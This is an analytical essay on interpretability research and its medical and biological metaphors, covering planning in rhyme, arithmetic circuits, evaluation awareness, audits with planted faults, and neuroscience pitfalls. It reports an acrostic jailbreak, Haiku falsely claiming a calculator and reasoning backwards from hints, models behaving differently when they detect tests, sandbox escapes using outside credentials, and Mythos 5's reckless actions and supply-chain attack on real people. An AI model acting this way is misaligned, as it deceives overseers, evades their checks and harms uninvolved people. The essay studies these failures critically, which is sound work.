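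In the explainer, Anthropic writes that Claude "will plan what it will say many words ahead", and calls the result powerful evidence that models may "think on much longer horizons" than one word. "Plan" is a fair summary of the strong experiments on the rabbit couplet, but it goes further than the evidence as a general statement about Claude. The researchers found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they investigated, a figure the explainer omits. Their transcoder may have lacked the right features for the other poems, or the model may not always plan.

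The same paper also describes a case in which Haiku did not plan a word before writing it. A user trying to get around Haiku's safeguards asked it to put together the first letters of "Babies Outlive Mustard Block" and explain how to make the result. Haiku wrote "BOMB", but Lindsey and colleagues found no internal representation of the whole word beforehand. Separate groups of features each contributed a letter or so, and the model had roughly a 10% chance of writing something like "BOMBO" instead. The researchers conclude that the model "doesn't know what it plans to say until it actually says it", which helps explain why Haiku did not refuse at once.

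### Looking for plans in other models

Researchers have since looked for planning in open models, and their results depend partly on what they count as a plan. Some earlier studies counted a model as planning if a probe could predict a later word from its activations. Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, object that a probe could also predict the later outputs of a model that only ever writes 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on, which requires no plan. They require that an internal representation of the later word cause the model to write that word, which they call forward planning. The representation must also cause the model to write words that lead up to it, which they call backward planning.

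Ameisen works at Anthropic, so this is more a follow-up than an outside check. He and Hanna studied five Qwen-3 models, from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. One task was to continue "Someone who handles financial records is", where the right article depends on a word the model hasn't written yet, "accountant". The smallest models always chose "a". The largest usually chose "an" when it was correct, and features for "accountant" were active beforehand. When the researchers switched off such features, the model did worse on "an" but hardly any worse on "a", the more common article. When smaller models failed to choose "an", amplifying the features to five times their usual strength often corrected them.

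On couplets, the same models met only half of the definition. Near the end of the second line, they retrieved the rhyme from the end of the first. When Hanna and Ameisen suppressed the rhyme features there and amplified those of another couplet, the larger models produced the new rhyme about 40% of the time. To test whether the models had also chosen earlier words to lead up to the new rhyme, the researchers deleted the last word from both the original lines and those written under steering, then had the steered model supply it again. It produced the new rhyme about as often in both cases, so the words written under steering had not made the rhyme more likely. In a few couplets, though, the 14-billion-parameter model had features that seemed to prepare short phrases, such as "in the night".

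Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026), in *What's the plan?*, reach a much more positive conclusion from 23 open models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. They averaged the activations at the end of lines that rhyme with "pain", subtracted the average for lines that rhyme with "sick", and added 1.5 times the difference to a single token at the end of a new first line:

$$x' = x + 1.5\,(\bar{x}_{\text{pain}} - \bar{x}_{\text{sick}})$$

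When steered, most models produced the new rhyme about as reliably as they rhymed without steering. Steering also changed the words leading up to the rhyme. Gemma 2 9B, which had written "Soaring above where true joy will sing", wrote "Soaring above bathed in a golden light" when the team steered it towards "-ight". In another test, the researchers removed the first line and the final word, and the models still supplied a word with the intended rhyme more often than chance. Maar and colleagues call implicit planning "a universal mechanism" that is present in models from 1 billion parameters up.

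The disagreement is partly about location. Steering worked consistently at the last word of the first line, which is the word the model has to rhyme with. Steering there would also change the rhyme of a model that improvises, looking back at that word only when it needs a rhyme. In Haiku, by contrast, candidate rhymes were active at the line break.

Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, compared the two places in Qwen3, Gemma-3 and Llama-3 models. Simple probes could predict the coming rhyme from activations at the line break, and did so better in larger models. The researchers then replaced those activations with ones from a couplet with another rhyme. Only Gemma-3-27B changed its rhymes substantially, with up to 63% of lines switching to the new one. Around its 30th layer, the influence moved from the last word to the line break, largely through five attention heads. In Qwen3-32B and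 Llama-3.1-70B, replacing the activations at the line break had almost no effect, even though they contained information about the rhyme, while changing the last word worked throughout. Probes alone would not have shown this difference between the three models.

Jacopin (2026), in *Planning or Improvisation?*, could not reproduce the location result in four small models, with at most 2.6 billion parameters. In one test he injected a word at the line break and let the model write the whole next line. In Gemma 2 2B, the injected word became the first word in 703 of 720 lines, and the rhyme didn't change. A typical result was "Around the beach he soon found out." To avoid relying on a transcoder, he also replaced all activations at the line break with those from a poem with a different rhyme. The new rhyme appeared in 11 of 1,260 lines, compared with 4 without the change, a difference that could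 easily be due to chance.

Jacopin calls this "a boundary condition rather than a refutation", because his models are probably hundreds of times smaller than Haiku and he had to find features by a different method. Together, the studies make the original finding more believable but less general. Gemma-3-27B can also use the line break as Haiku apparently does, but most of the open models tested seem to rhyme by looking back.

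### "In its head" and "unaware": 36 + 59

Anthropic reports that Claude can add numbers "in its head" (the quotation marks are Anthropic's). In the paper, the phrase means specifically that the model does the work during the forward pass instead of writing out the steps. For the sum 36 + 59, the graph shows two main paths. One estimates that the answer is near 92. The other uses features for numbers ending in 6 and 9 to work out that the answer ends in 5. Neither path is enough to determine the answer alone, but if "near 92" means from 88 to 97, only 95 satisfies both.

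This mechanism has better support than most because Lindsey and colleagues also found part of it in unexpected contexts. The feature for adding 6 and 9 was active in tables of astronomical measurements and in academic citations. In a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, it helped the model predict the year, since 1959 plus 36 is 1995. When the researchers replaced it with a feature that adds 9 and 9, the prediction changed to 1998. The finding is well tested, so the phrase "in its head" is harmless as long as readers don't picture a person silently doing sums.

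The word "unaware" is harder to defend. When the researchers asked Haiku how it got 95, it described the method taught in schools, adding 6 and 9, carrying the 1 and then adding the tens. The graph for its answer showed the two paths instead. Anthropic writes that Claude "seems to be unaware" of its own strategies, but the researchers showed only that the model's description of its method doesn't match the mechanism they traced.

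Anthropic offers a likely explanation. The model learned to explain arithmetic by imitating explanations that people had written, but had to learn to do arithmetic without such examples. On this account, the two skills developed separately, so there is no reason to expect the model's explanations to match its methods. "Unaware" is literally true of anything without awareness, including a calculator, but it suggests that the model is aware of other things. "Cannot accurately describe" would convey the finding without raising the question of awareness.

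### "Bullshitting": the cosine of 23,423

The researchers gave Haiku math problems to solve in writing. When it needed the square root of 0.64, its written steps matched the graph of its internal computation, which contained features for the square root of 64. When it needed the cosine of 23,423, which it can't work out directly, it claimed to have used a calculator, though it didn't have one.

Anthropic says that Claude sometimes engages in what the philosopher Harry Frankfurt called bullshitting, which it defines as coming up with any answer "without caring whether it is true or false". It also says that its techniques "reveal no evidence at all" of a calculation. The lack of evidence is a finding, but a limited one, because the graphs miss much of what the model does. Lindsey and colleagues say so, and mention that the model could be using statistics to improve its guess, a caveat that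 Anthropic's explainer omits. The cosine of a random angle is more likely to be near 1 or −1 than near 0. It is above 0.9 or below −0.9 about 29% of the time, compared with 10% if all values were equally likely.

The experiment usefully shows that Haiku gave an answer with no visible calculation behind it and made a false claim about how it got there. It did not measure whether Haiku cared about the truth. A student who guesses on an exam also does no calculation but may care a great deal about being right.

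In a variant of the problem, the researchers told Haiku that someone had worked out the final answer by hand and got 4. The next step was to multiply the cosine by 5, and the graph showed the model dividing 4 by 5 to get a cosine of 0.8. When the researchers changed the suggested answer, the written reasoning consistently ended at the new one. In the square-root problem, the model still got 8 for the root of 64 whatever they suggested. Lindsey and colleagues call the cosine behaviour "motivated reasoning". This again adds a motive to what they found, but the more specific "working backwards from the hint" describes the finding and can be used to predict what will happen when the hint changes. They couldn't determine why the model used the hint at all, since this probably depends on attention, which the graphs don't explain.

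### When a mental verb is worth using

Verbs like "plan" can be defended as an efficient way to make predictions. Someone who hears that Haiku plans to end a line with "rabbit" can guess, without knowing anything about transcoders, that replacing the plan will change the words leading up to the rhyme. Dennett defends mental language in this way, and the defence is stronger in interpretability research than in everyday conversation. A chatbot user who says the bot is planning has only the text to go on, while Lindsey and colleagues could change the supposed plan and see whether the line changed with it.

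One objection to the same verbs is that they imply intention and experience, which readers are already inclined to attribute to language models. *LLMorphism* (2026) suggests that people rely on a rule of thumb that anything producing fluent and responsive language has a mind. The rule worked well when only people could produce such language. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* recalls that Descartes considered it the one reliable outward sign of thought, because he believed that no machine could use words appropriately in every kind of situation. *AI and World Models* (2026) argues that the habit of inferring mental states in anything that converses, Dennett's "intentional stance", now seriously misleads people about language models, though it also contributes to the models' popularity.

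*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* locates the danger in a mismatch between how strongly a model seems to have a capacity and how good the evidence for it is. That suggests judging each anthropomorphic word separately instead of banning or allowing them all. "Plans" is well supported if it means that a representation of a later word affects the words before it. The features involved seem to represent the word "rabbit" in general, though, and count as a plan only because of where they are active and what they do there. "Unaware" and "bullshitting" are less well supported, because there is no measurement of awareness or of indifference to truth.

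### Whether to study the parts at all

The biology metaphor also implies that researchers should study a model by taking it apart. Hendrycks and Hiscott (2025), in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*, think this is the wrong approach to complex systems. Meteorologists don't predict the weather by tracking every molecule, and few psychologists explain behaviour neuron by neuron. A model's behaviour likewise depends on a huge number of weak interactions, which may not correspond to steps a person could follow.

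They also argue that any explanation short enough for a person to grasp must leave things out, because the parameters of an advanced model take up terabytes. If a paragraph could capture what the model does, developers could presumably have built a far smaller model. A short explanation will tend to omit the unusual cases, where the risks often are. Even an explanation that holds for 99.9% of prompts fails on a thousand in every million, and people who want to misuse the model will look for those.

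Hendrycks and Hiscott also cite the field's disappointing results. Saliency maps highlight the parts of an image that supposedly affect a network's output, but a 2020 study found that the maps barely changed when researchers set some of the network's layers to random values. A neuron in the language model BERT seemed to have a clear meaning, but researchers found a different one when they tried another set of sentences. Researchers spent months identifying components for one task in a 70-billion-parameter DeepMind model, and these did worse when the task's format changed slightly. Hendrycks and Hiscott recommend "representation engineering", which uses patterns of activity across many neurons to detect or change properties such as honesty. Hendrycks helped develop this approach, so he isn't a neutral judge of it.

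The argument about size is a convincing objection to seeking a complete explanation of a model, but most circuit research has a smaller aim. A physician can explain how the kidney filters blood without explaining the whole body, and an explanation of how Haiku adds 6 and 9 doesn't have to cover how it writes poetry. Biologists also take organisms apart, down to cells and molecules, but they stop before subatomic particles because explanations at that level would be useless to them. Researchers who study features instead of individual parameters have made a similar choice, though it is less certain that they have stopped at the right level.

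Lindsey and colleagues answer such critics by defending circuit tracing as a useful source of hypotheses. Few people would have guessed that a feature for adding 6 and 9 helps to date a journal article. Lindsey and colleagues also expect simpler, top-down methods to keep contributing substantially, so the disagreement is mainly about where to spend money and effort. The critics have a strong point there, since Google DeepMind's team also found that simple tools often do better on practical tasks. But Hendrycks and Hiscott go too far in claiming that no finding has stood the test of time, because the route from Dallas through Texas to Austin has since been found in a different company's model.

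The two approaches may also overlap. In a comment on the article, a reader reported that he and his colleagues had removed 15 features, one at a time, from a small Llama model fine-tuned on the *Meditations* of Marcus Aurelius. Removing 13 of them had almost no effect, but some groups of features that tended to be active together had effects two to seven times larger than that of the best single feature. The report is informal, but it suggests that researchers can use features to find the larger patterns that Hendrycks and Hiscott want to study.

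### Laws in place of organs

Some researchers, many of them with a background in physics, would replace the metaphor altogether. Their example is a gas. Nobody can follow all its molecules, but a few measurable quantities obey a simple law:

$$pV = NkT$$

Anyone who knows the volume, temperature and number of molecules of a gas can calculate its pressure without knowing what any particular molecule is doing. These researchers hope to find similar quantities for language models, and perhaps a principle as general as the second law of thermodynamics, which rules out perpetual-motion machines regardless of their mechanism. They are encouraged by signs that networks with different designs develop similar internal representations and follow similar paths during training. They also complain that the biological approach adds to the complexity it is supposed to reduce, since it produces millions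 of features that researchers must then interpret.

Scaling laws are the physics approach's nearest thing to a success so far. They predict how a model's average error falls as developers add parameters, data and computation. They don't predict which mechanism a model will use to write a couplet, or which prompt will get past its safeguards. Critics of the approach think this is a general weakness. If one prompt in a million makes a model do something dangerous, it will barely change the average. To be useful, a quantity would also have to be one that developers can change easily and predictably. The contrast between biology and physics is also somewhat artificial, because biologists use statistical physics and physicists study abrupt transitions as well as smooth regularities. Supporters of the physics approach mostly accept that both kinds of work are useful.

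Research on planning needs both general trends and detailed study of individual models. Hanna and Ameisen found that planning becomes more common as Qwen-3 models grow, which is the kind of trend a physicist might look for, but they had to identify particular features to measure it. A law based on size alone would have been wrong about the models Ma and Rui tested, because the 27-billion-parameter Gemma used the line break and the 70-billion-parameter Llama did not.

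## "MRI for AI": interpretability as medical diagnosis

In April 2025, a month after Anthropic published its study of Haiku's "biology", Amodei compared interpretability to medical imaging. He argued that talking to a model is a poor way to find out whether it deceives people, much like asking someone whether they are a terrorist, because a deceptive model would deceive the questioner. An instrument that examines the model's internals wouldn't depend on its answers.

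### A goal, a tool and a forecast

At the start of the essay, Amodei describes the goal as an "MRI" that "would fully reveal the inner workings of an AI model". He later describes a checkup that would probably find a wide range of problems, including tendencies to lie or seek power. Developers would use it as a doctor uses MRI, to diagnose a disease and, after prescribing a drug, to see how the treatment is working. He also thinks that looking inside models might let developers block all "jailbreaks", the tricks people use to get around a model's safeguards.

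Halfway through the essay, Amodei describes the MRI as something Anthropic already has. Just before discussing Golden Gate Claude, he writes that "the MRI of interpretability" can help researchers develop and refine interventions. But the Golden Gate experiment didn't diagnose anything, because amplifying one feature doesn't show whether the rest of the model is sound.

Towards the end, Amodei forecasts when this MRI will be ready. He would "bet strongly" that within 5 to 10 years, between 2030 and 2035, interpretability will be a reliable way to diagnose problems in even very advanced AI. He also says the company's goal is that interpretability "can reliably detect most model problems" by 2027.

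In places Amodei writes as if Anthropic had already reached the goal. A year earlier, he says, "we couldn't trace the thoughts of a neural network" or identify millions of concepts inside one, and "today we can". At the time, Anthropic's researchers got a satisfying picture for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and nobody had checked most of the millions of concept labels. Amodei does say that researchers have found only a small number of circuits, by a manual process, and in discussing regulation he calls AI MRI "nascent and undeveloped". But hospital MRI is a mature technology, so the name makes all three uses sound mature too.

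### What makes a scan diagnostic

A detailed picture is not yet a diagnosis. Doctors can diagnose a tumour from a scan because researchers have compared scans of people who had tumours with scans of people who didn't, and used an independent check, such as a biopsy, to tell the two groups apart. Such comparisons give two rates:

$$\text{sensitivity} = \frac{\text{sick people with an alarm}}{\text{all sick people}}, \qquad \text{specificity} = \frac{\text{healthy people without an alarm}}{\text{all healthy people}}$$

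A scan can have high sensitivity and specificity and still produce mostly false alarms if the disease is rare. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 1% of 10,000 models have a dangerous fault and that a scan has 95% sensitivity and 95% specificity. The scan would correctly flag 95 faulty models and wrongly flag 495 others.

| | Fault | No fault | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm | 95 | 495 | 590 |
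| No alarm | 5 | 9,405 | 9,410 |
| Total | 100 | 9,900 | 10,000 |

Only 95 of the 590 alarms, or about 16%, are correct. A clear result is much more reliable, since only about one in 1,900 of the models the scan clears has the fault. Rescanning the flagged models would raise the share of correct alarms to about 78%, but only if the second scan's errors were unrelated to those of the first. If the first scan went wrong because researchers had mislabelled a feature, a second scan that relies on the same label will go wrong too.

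No developer has 10,000 models, and the 1% is not an estimate, because nobody knows how common dangerous faults are. Individual outputs are easier to count. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1, which reports the company's tests of the model, describes rare cases of the model working around safety controls. These made up fewer than 0.01% of the outputs that Anthropic monitored. If the imaginary scan checked a million outputs and 100 of them were such cases, it would raise 95 correct alarms and 49,995 false ones. Someone would have to check more than 500 alarms, on average, to find each real case.

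Researchers also lack the equivalent of a biopsy for language models. They can plant a fault in a model, but it may be easier or harder to find than one that arises in ordinary training. They also have no model they know to be free of faults. If a scan flags a fault in an ordinary model and investigators then find nothing, the alarm may have been false, or they may have missed something.

Even an accurate scan may not be worth doing. If it finds an untreatable disease slightly earlier, for example, it may not improve anyone's health. Medical researchers test whether a scan helps by assigning some patients to be scanned and others not, then comparing their health. The corresponding question for AI is whether inspecting models' internals leads developers to release safer models, or at least to find more faults than they would by spending the same time with other tools.

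The comparison with medicine is weakest when it comes to treatment. A model trained until its scan looks normal may only look normal, whereas a tumour doesn't change to suit the scanner. In a footnote, Amodei compares interpretability to a test set, the examples that machine-learning researchers keep out of training so that they can measure a model's performance fairly. He recommends that developers be very hesitant to train a model directly on interpretability results, and that they avoid consulting those results too many times while adjusting a single model, because each consultation leaks a little information about the test into the training. A doctor can scan and treat a patient as often as needed, but by Amodei's reasoning, a developer who did the same with a model would gradually make the scan less reliable.

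### Auditing models with planted faults

The essay's closest equivalent to a clinical trial is an Anthropic exercise in which a "red team" deliberately introduced a fault into a model and several "blue teams" had to find it. Amodei's example of such a fault is a tendency to exploit a loophole in a task. He reports that multiple blue teams succeeded and that some "productively applied interpretability tools during the investigation".

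This is better evidence than a demonstration like Golden Gate Claude, because the investigators had to find a fault that other people had chosen. But one faulty model is too few to estimate sensitivity, and estimating specificity would also require testing sound models, to see whether investigators "find" faults in them. The blue teams in Amodei's account knew that something was wrong, whereas a developer about to release a model doesn't know whether it has a fault.

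Amodei's account also doesn't establish how much the interpretability tools contributed. He doesn't say how many teams there were or what each could access, and he doesn't compare the teams that used the tools with those that didn't. He claims only that the tools were useful to some of the teams. ZME Science added a comparison when it retold the essay, writing that some teams succeeded, "especially when using interpretability tools".

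A later Anthropic study did make such a comparison, with AI agents instead of human teams. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) introduced the tool in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*. It consists of two language models. One turns a set of activations into a written description, and the other tries to rebuild the activations from that description alone. Training rewards the pair for accurate reconstruction, much as it does with a sparse autoencoder, but the information has to pass through ordinary language instead of a list of features.

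The researchers tested the tool on an automated benchmark in which agents investigate an intentionally misaligned model from start to finish. Agents with the tool did better than the baselines, and could succeed even without access to the model's training data, which could reveal the planted fault. This is evidence that examining a model's internals can help an investigation. But the fault was planted, and the result doesn't show how often the same agents would wrongly report a fault in a sound model.

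This tool's output resembles a radiologist's report more than a scan. Both of its language models begin as copies of the model under study, as if the radiologist had started out as a copy of the patient. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that nothing in the training explicitly encourages the descriptions to be faithful. A fluent description could therefore be wrong about the activations without looking wrong. In their case studies, they checked what the descriptions suggested against other methods, including other interpretability techniques.

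### What inspection contributed to releases in 2026

Many of those case studies came from Anthropic's audit of Claude Opus 4.6 before its release. The tool revealed "unverbalized evaluation awareness", where the model's internal patterns indicated that it was treating a conversation as a test although it didn't say so. This matters because a model that recognises tests may behave well only during them. Anthropic had already found that Sonnet 4.5 misbehaved more often when researchers subtracted the pattern for being tested. The blogger thezvi, in *Claude Opus 4.6*, quotes a similar finding that suppressing such patterns in the newer model modestly increased some kinds of misaligned behaviour.

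Outside evaluators had the same worry without using the tool. According to *Where we are on evaluation awareness*, a LessWrong post, Apollo Research saw so much test awareness in early versions of Opus 4.6 that it doubted it could learn much about the model's alignment without substantial further experiments. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, named test awareness as its main concern about Anthropic's assessment. Asking a model whether it is behaving well only because it is being tested has the weakness that Amodei pointed out, so inspecting its internals can help in a way that conversation can't.

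By September 2026, inspection of model internals had a regular but modest place in Anthropic's reports. In the Mythos 5.1 card, it takes up about four pages of more than 200, and Anthropic put it under the heading "Reliability of this alignment assessment". This placement suggests that the company uses inspection largely to judge how far it can trust its other tests, which is closer to checking that a patient's test results are valid than to performing a full-body scan.

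Two months later, Anthropic had measured this in its automated tests of Mythos 5.2, as the LessWrong contributor cheema (2026) describes in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*. An investigator with interpretability tools reviews each transcript, and a judge model scores it from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means that the interpretability readings connect the tested model's awareness of the test to a concrete choice it made. Mythos 5.2 scored 6 or more on 43% of transcripts, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5.

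This is closer to a diagnostic result than anything in Amodei's essay, but its meaning depends on how often the judge is wrong. Suppose, again with invented rates, that the procedure flags 90% of the transcripts in which the model really did act on its awareness, and 30% of the others. If the true share is *p*, then

$$0.9\,p + 0.3\,(1 - p) = 0.43,$$

which gives a *p* of about 22%, roughly half the reported figure. The increase from one model to the next would still be real as long as the error rates had stayed the same. *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card* raises a related problem with an earlier model's tests. The evaluators came largely from the same family of models as the one they were evaluating, so when they agree, they may simply share the same assumptions.

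cheema's main complaint is that Anthropic offers little or no estimate of how the awareness changes Mythos 5.2's behaviour, or even of whether it makes the model behave better or worse. That information would affect how people read the company's other results. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports a test with more than 1,800 scenarios in a deliberately weakened sandbox, a closed environment meant to contain a model. Mythos 5 used files or credentials from outside the sandbox in 39% of them, Mythos 5.1 in 21%, Opus 5.5 in 3.3% and Mythos 5.2 in 3.1%. A sceptic might put the improvement down to models that are better at spotting tests. The internal readings count somewhat against this, because the biggest relative drop, between Mythos 5.1 and Opus 5.5, came with hardly any change in awareness. But the readings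 come from a different set of tests, so they can't settle the question.

Anthropic got less warning from inspection about the most serious incidents of the year. In June, it wrote in its report on Mythos 5 that the model sometimes took reckless or destructive actions to achieve a user's goals, and that interpretability analyses "indicate that it is aware that these actions are transgressive". Fable 5 is the version of Mythos 5 with stricter safeguards. On 24 July, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 noted that the company had assessed Fable 5, its most capable generally available model, as posing very low alignment risk.

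That same month, during a cybersecurity test by the UK's AI Security Institute, Mythos 5 attempted a supply-chain attack, which means tampering with software or components that other people rely on. It targeted real people who had nothing to do with the test. After this and other incidents came to light, Anthropic raised its assessment of alignment risk from "very low" to "low". In the Mythos 5.1 card, it attributed the change to greater uncertainty following the disclosures. In the medical metaphor, the diagnosis changed because of symptoms. The scan had detected some of the recklessness, which the June report mentions, but neither the scan nor Anthropic's other tests had led the company to give it enough weight.

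The word "aware" in the June report also needs careful reading. If researchers found that patterns they associate with wrongdoing were active while a model acted, this would count against the explanation that the model had no information that the action was wrong. It wouldn't establish that the model understood what it was doing as a guilty person would. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the incident in simulation. The model frequently reasoned, with invalid justifications, that its targets were part of the test. But it also frequently attacked in situations where, when they asked it directly, it stated that an attack would harm real people. They worked from the model's behaviour and reasoning, and recommend that evaluators treat bad behaviour as important evidence even when a model seems to believe that nothing is real.

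Anthropic kept the risk at "low" in its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 and again for Mythos 5.2. Internal inspection is only part of the reasoning. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, gives four grounds for thinking that a severe hidden fault affecting all of a model's behaviour is very unlikely, including experience with earlier models, an analysis of the training process and the alignment assessment. One limitation it lists is that test awareness may be more common than the company believes. The blogger thezvi writes in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* that Anthropic conceded that Mythos 5.2's greater capabilities had weakened the argument from the alignment assessment, but considered its conclusion well enough supported without that argument. thezvi tentatively agrees with the rating, but asks what result in the cybersecurity tests would have changed Anthropic's mind.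 A doctor usually knows before a test which result would call for treatment, so the same question applies to the internal readings.

According to thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, OpenAI signed agreements in November 2026 with four outside assessors, including Goodfire, which will place interpretability researchers inside the company. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) criticises the limits on what the assessors can see, and finds Goodfire's promise of "deep access" the vaguest of the four. Goodfire also plans to use its platform to monitor training runs, debug undesired behaviour and improve alignment. This is a sensible use of a tool that finds faults, but Amodei's footnote warns about it. If OpenAI repeatedly changes a model in response to Goodfire's readings, a final reading that shows no faults will be weaker evidence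 that the model is safe.

Anthropic's goal for 2027 was to detect most model problems reliably. To show it had met that goal, the company would need a list of problems and a detection rate for each. In 2026 it reported mainly a way to check for one problem, test awareness, which is important because it affects the value of the other tests.

### Asking for time to build the scanner

Amodei wants governments to make companies publish their safety practices, including how they use interpretability to test models before release, so that companies can learn from one another and the public can see which of them behave more responsibly. He doesn't want governments to mandate AI MRIs, at least for now, because it isn't clear what such a law should require.

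This proposal doesn't depend on the forecast. If interpretability turns out to be little use, disclosure will help people find that out. cheema could criticise the 43% figure only because Anthropic had published it. Disclosure can also cover what models do, as in Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), which describes cases such as Claude submitting a sensitive form on a real website. The main weakness is that companies can publish selectively. California has since passed a transparency law, SB 53. According to thezvi, in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Amodei counts it among the good causes Anthropic has supported. But thezvi also criticises a leaked Anthropic draft of a federal bill that would override significant parts of state law.

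Amodei relies much more on the scanner in arguing for his other request, American controls on the export of advanced chips to China. He argues that the controls could give interpretability more time. If democracies have a clear lead as they approach very powerful AI, they can "spend" some of it on making interpretability more reliable before going further. He thinks even a one- or two-year lead could determine whether the AI MRI essentially works by the time it is needed. If China and the United States reached very powerful AI at the same time, he expects neither could slow down.

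There is a reasonable case for making policy to support an instrument that doesn't exist yet. If governments wait for proof that it works, they may miss the period when it would have been most useful. Amodei also points out that partial success is possible, since each advance lets researchers diagnose somewhat more. Even a partial instrument, like the one Anthropic now uses to look for test awareness, has some value. He argues that export controls are a good idea for other reasons, so interpretability only adds to the case for them.

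The essay's dates are a problem for this argument, however. Amodei thought that AI equivalent to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" could arrive as soon as 2026 or 2027, but he forecast a reliable scan between 2030 and 2035. A lead of one or two years would not close that gap of three to nine years. The extra time would be decisive if Anthropic came close to its 2027 goal, but Amodei says he would bet on the much slower forecast.

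A lead also helps interpretability only if companies use it for that purpose, and export controls don't require them to. In another footnote, Amodei is "quite skeptical" that any slowdown is possible even among companies in democratic countries, because AI is worth so much money. He thinks truly compelling evidence of danger might just make one possible, and that interpretability is the most likely source of such evidence. The argument is almost circular, since companies need time to develop interpretability but may not take that time until researchers have used it to find something alarming.

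Anthropic also has a commercial interest in the outcome. Amodei writes that the company will try to gain an advantage from interpretability in industries where customers need explanations for decisions, and export controls hold back its Chinese competitors whether or not anyone builds the scanner. Amodei may still be right, and thezvi agrees that Anthropic's policy positions, which include refusing to sell to companies based in China, have cost it a good deal. But the commercial interest is a reason to ask for evidence from outside the company and to restate the argument without the metaphor. "We need two more years of research that may enable us to detect some dangerous faults" is closer to the evidence than "We need two more years to finish the MRI", which suggests a known machine that only has to be completed. The version without the metaphor also makes a weaker case for restricting trade.

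Events in late 2026 suggest that Amodei was too pessimistic about companies slowing down, though perhaps not by much. When Anthropic went public in November, he promised that it would take as long over training and release as it needed to be confident that its systems would remain safe and under human control. Exame's *Do fim do mundo ao próximo Claude* (2026) observed that the company had not yet shown how this would change its products. Eleven days later, according to HuffPost Greece's *Anthropic*, he announced that the company had postponed the first stage of training its next generation of models from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks, and was moving dozens of employees to cybersecurity, monitoring and safeguards. He described the delay as a precaution that no incident had prompted, so it did not depend on an alarming scan of a model.

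## Neuroscience methods tested on a dead salmon and a computer chip

Anthropic's brochure compares interpretability to MRI and EEG scans, and Amodei hopes for an "MRI" that reveals a model's inner workings. Leading researchers have called the field the "neuroscience of artificial neural networks", according to *NeuroAI for AI Safety* (2024). There are real parallels. For example, the curve detectors that Olah and colleagues described in 2020 resemble cells that neuroscientists had long studied in the visual areas of primate brains. But neuroscientists have shown that their own methods can produce convincing but false results, or true results that explain very little.

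### "Active" voxels in a dead fish

In 2009, the psychologist Craig Bennett and his colleagues put a dead Atlantic salmon in a brain scanner. They showed it photographs of people in social situations and asked it which emotion each person was feeling. They had bought the fish at a market about an hour earlier, according to Live Science's *Dead Salmon 'Responds' to Pictures of People*.

Functional MRI measures changes in blood oxygen, an indirect sign of neural activity, in thousands of small blocks of tissue called voxels. For their poster, *Neural correlates of interspecies perspective taking in the post-mortem Atlantic Salmon*, Bennett, Baird and colleagues (2009) tested whether each voxel's signal changed when a photograph was on the screen. They called a voxel active if chance alone would produce such a large change less than once in 1,000 tests, and if the voxel belonged to a group of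 at least three. Of the 8,064 voxels, 16 passed, including a cluster inside the dead salmon's brain cavity.

A threshold of one in 1,000 sounds strict, but the researchers applied it thousands of times. The number of voxels one would expect to pass by chance is

$$8{,}064 \times 0.001 \approx 8,$$

and if the voxels were independent, the probability of at least one false alarm would be 1 − 0.999<sup>8,064</sup>, or more than 99.9%. A typical scan has about 130,000 voxels, so about 130 would pass by chance. Requiring groups of three helps less than one might think, because neighbouring voxels tend to vary together and false alarms therefore come in clumps.

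Researchers can correct for this in two main ways. One is to limit the probability of any false alarm in the whole scan. The simplest method, the Bonferroni correction, divides the acceptable probability by the number of tests. To keep that probability at 5% for the salmon, each voxel would have to pass a threshold of 0.05/8,064, or about one in 161,000. Bennett and colleagues used a less strict method that accounts for the similarity of neighbouring voxels. The other way is to limit the expected share of false alarms among the voxels reported as active. If chance would produce about eight active voxels and researchers find 16, about half are probably false alarms, far above the usual limit of 5%. With either correction, the salmon had no active voxels, even when Bennett and colleagues relaxed the limit to 25%.

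These corrections were available in all the major software packages, but many researchers didn't use them. Bennett and colleagues later published the study in the *Journal of Serendipitous and Unexpected Results*. They reported that 347 of 490 brain-imaging studies from 2008 in the five journals they checked had corrected for multiple comparisons. At one conference poster session, only 9 of 42 researchers had. Bennett and colleagues acknowledged that a stricter threshold also hides some real effects.

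The same arithmetic applies to a dictionary of features. The largest dictionary for Claude 3 Sonnet had about 12 million active features. If researchers searched all of them for a link to some unrelated property and accepted any match with a one in 1,000 probability of arising by chance, they would find about 12,000 chance matches. A match is much stronger evidence if the researchers chose the feature in advance, or if the match also holds on new text.

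Bennett and colleagues distinguish this problem from another, in which researchers select voxels for their strong correlation and then use the same data to report how strong it is. The reported correlation will be too high, because the voxels were selected partly on the basis of chance noise. Something similar can happen when interpretability researchers try an intervention at several layers and report the result from the layer with the largest effect, as Anthropic's team typically did in its circuit-tracing work. They would have to test the chosen layer on new prompts to find out how large the effect usually is.

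### Looking for the Donkey Kong transistor

Jonas and Kording (2017) studied a problem that statistical correction wouldn't have fixed. In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, they investigated a chip that engineers understand completely as if it were a brain. The chip was from the MOS 6502 family, used in the Apple I and the Atari video game system. Other people had photographed it under a microscope and worked out how its 3,510 transistors are connected, so Jonas and Kording could simulate every transistor while the chip ran Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall. They treated these three games as an animal's "behaviours".

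Neuroscientists often learn what a part of the brain does by observing what an animal or patient can no longer do after a lesion, which is damage to that part. Jonas and Kording lesioned the chip's transistors one at a time by forcing each to stay on, then checked whether each game still drew its first picture.

| Games that failed to start | Transistors | Share |
|---|---|---|
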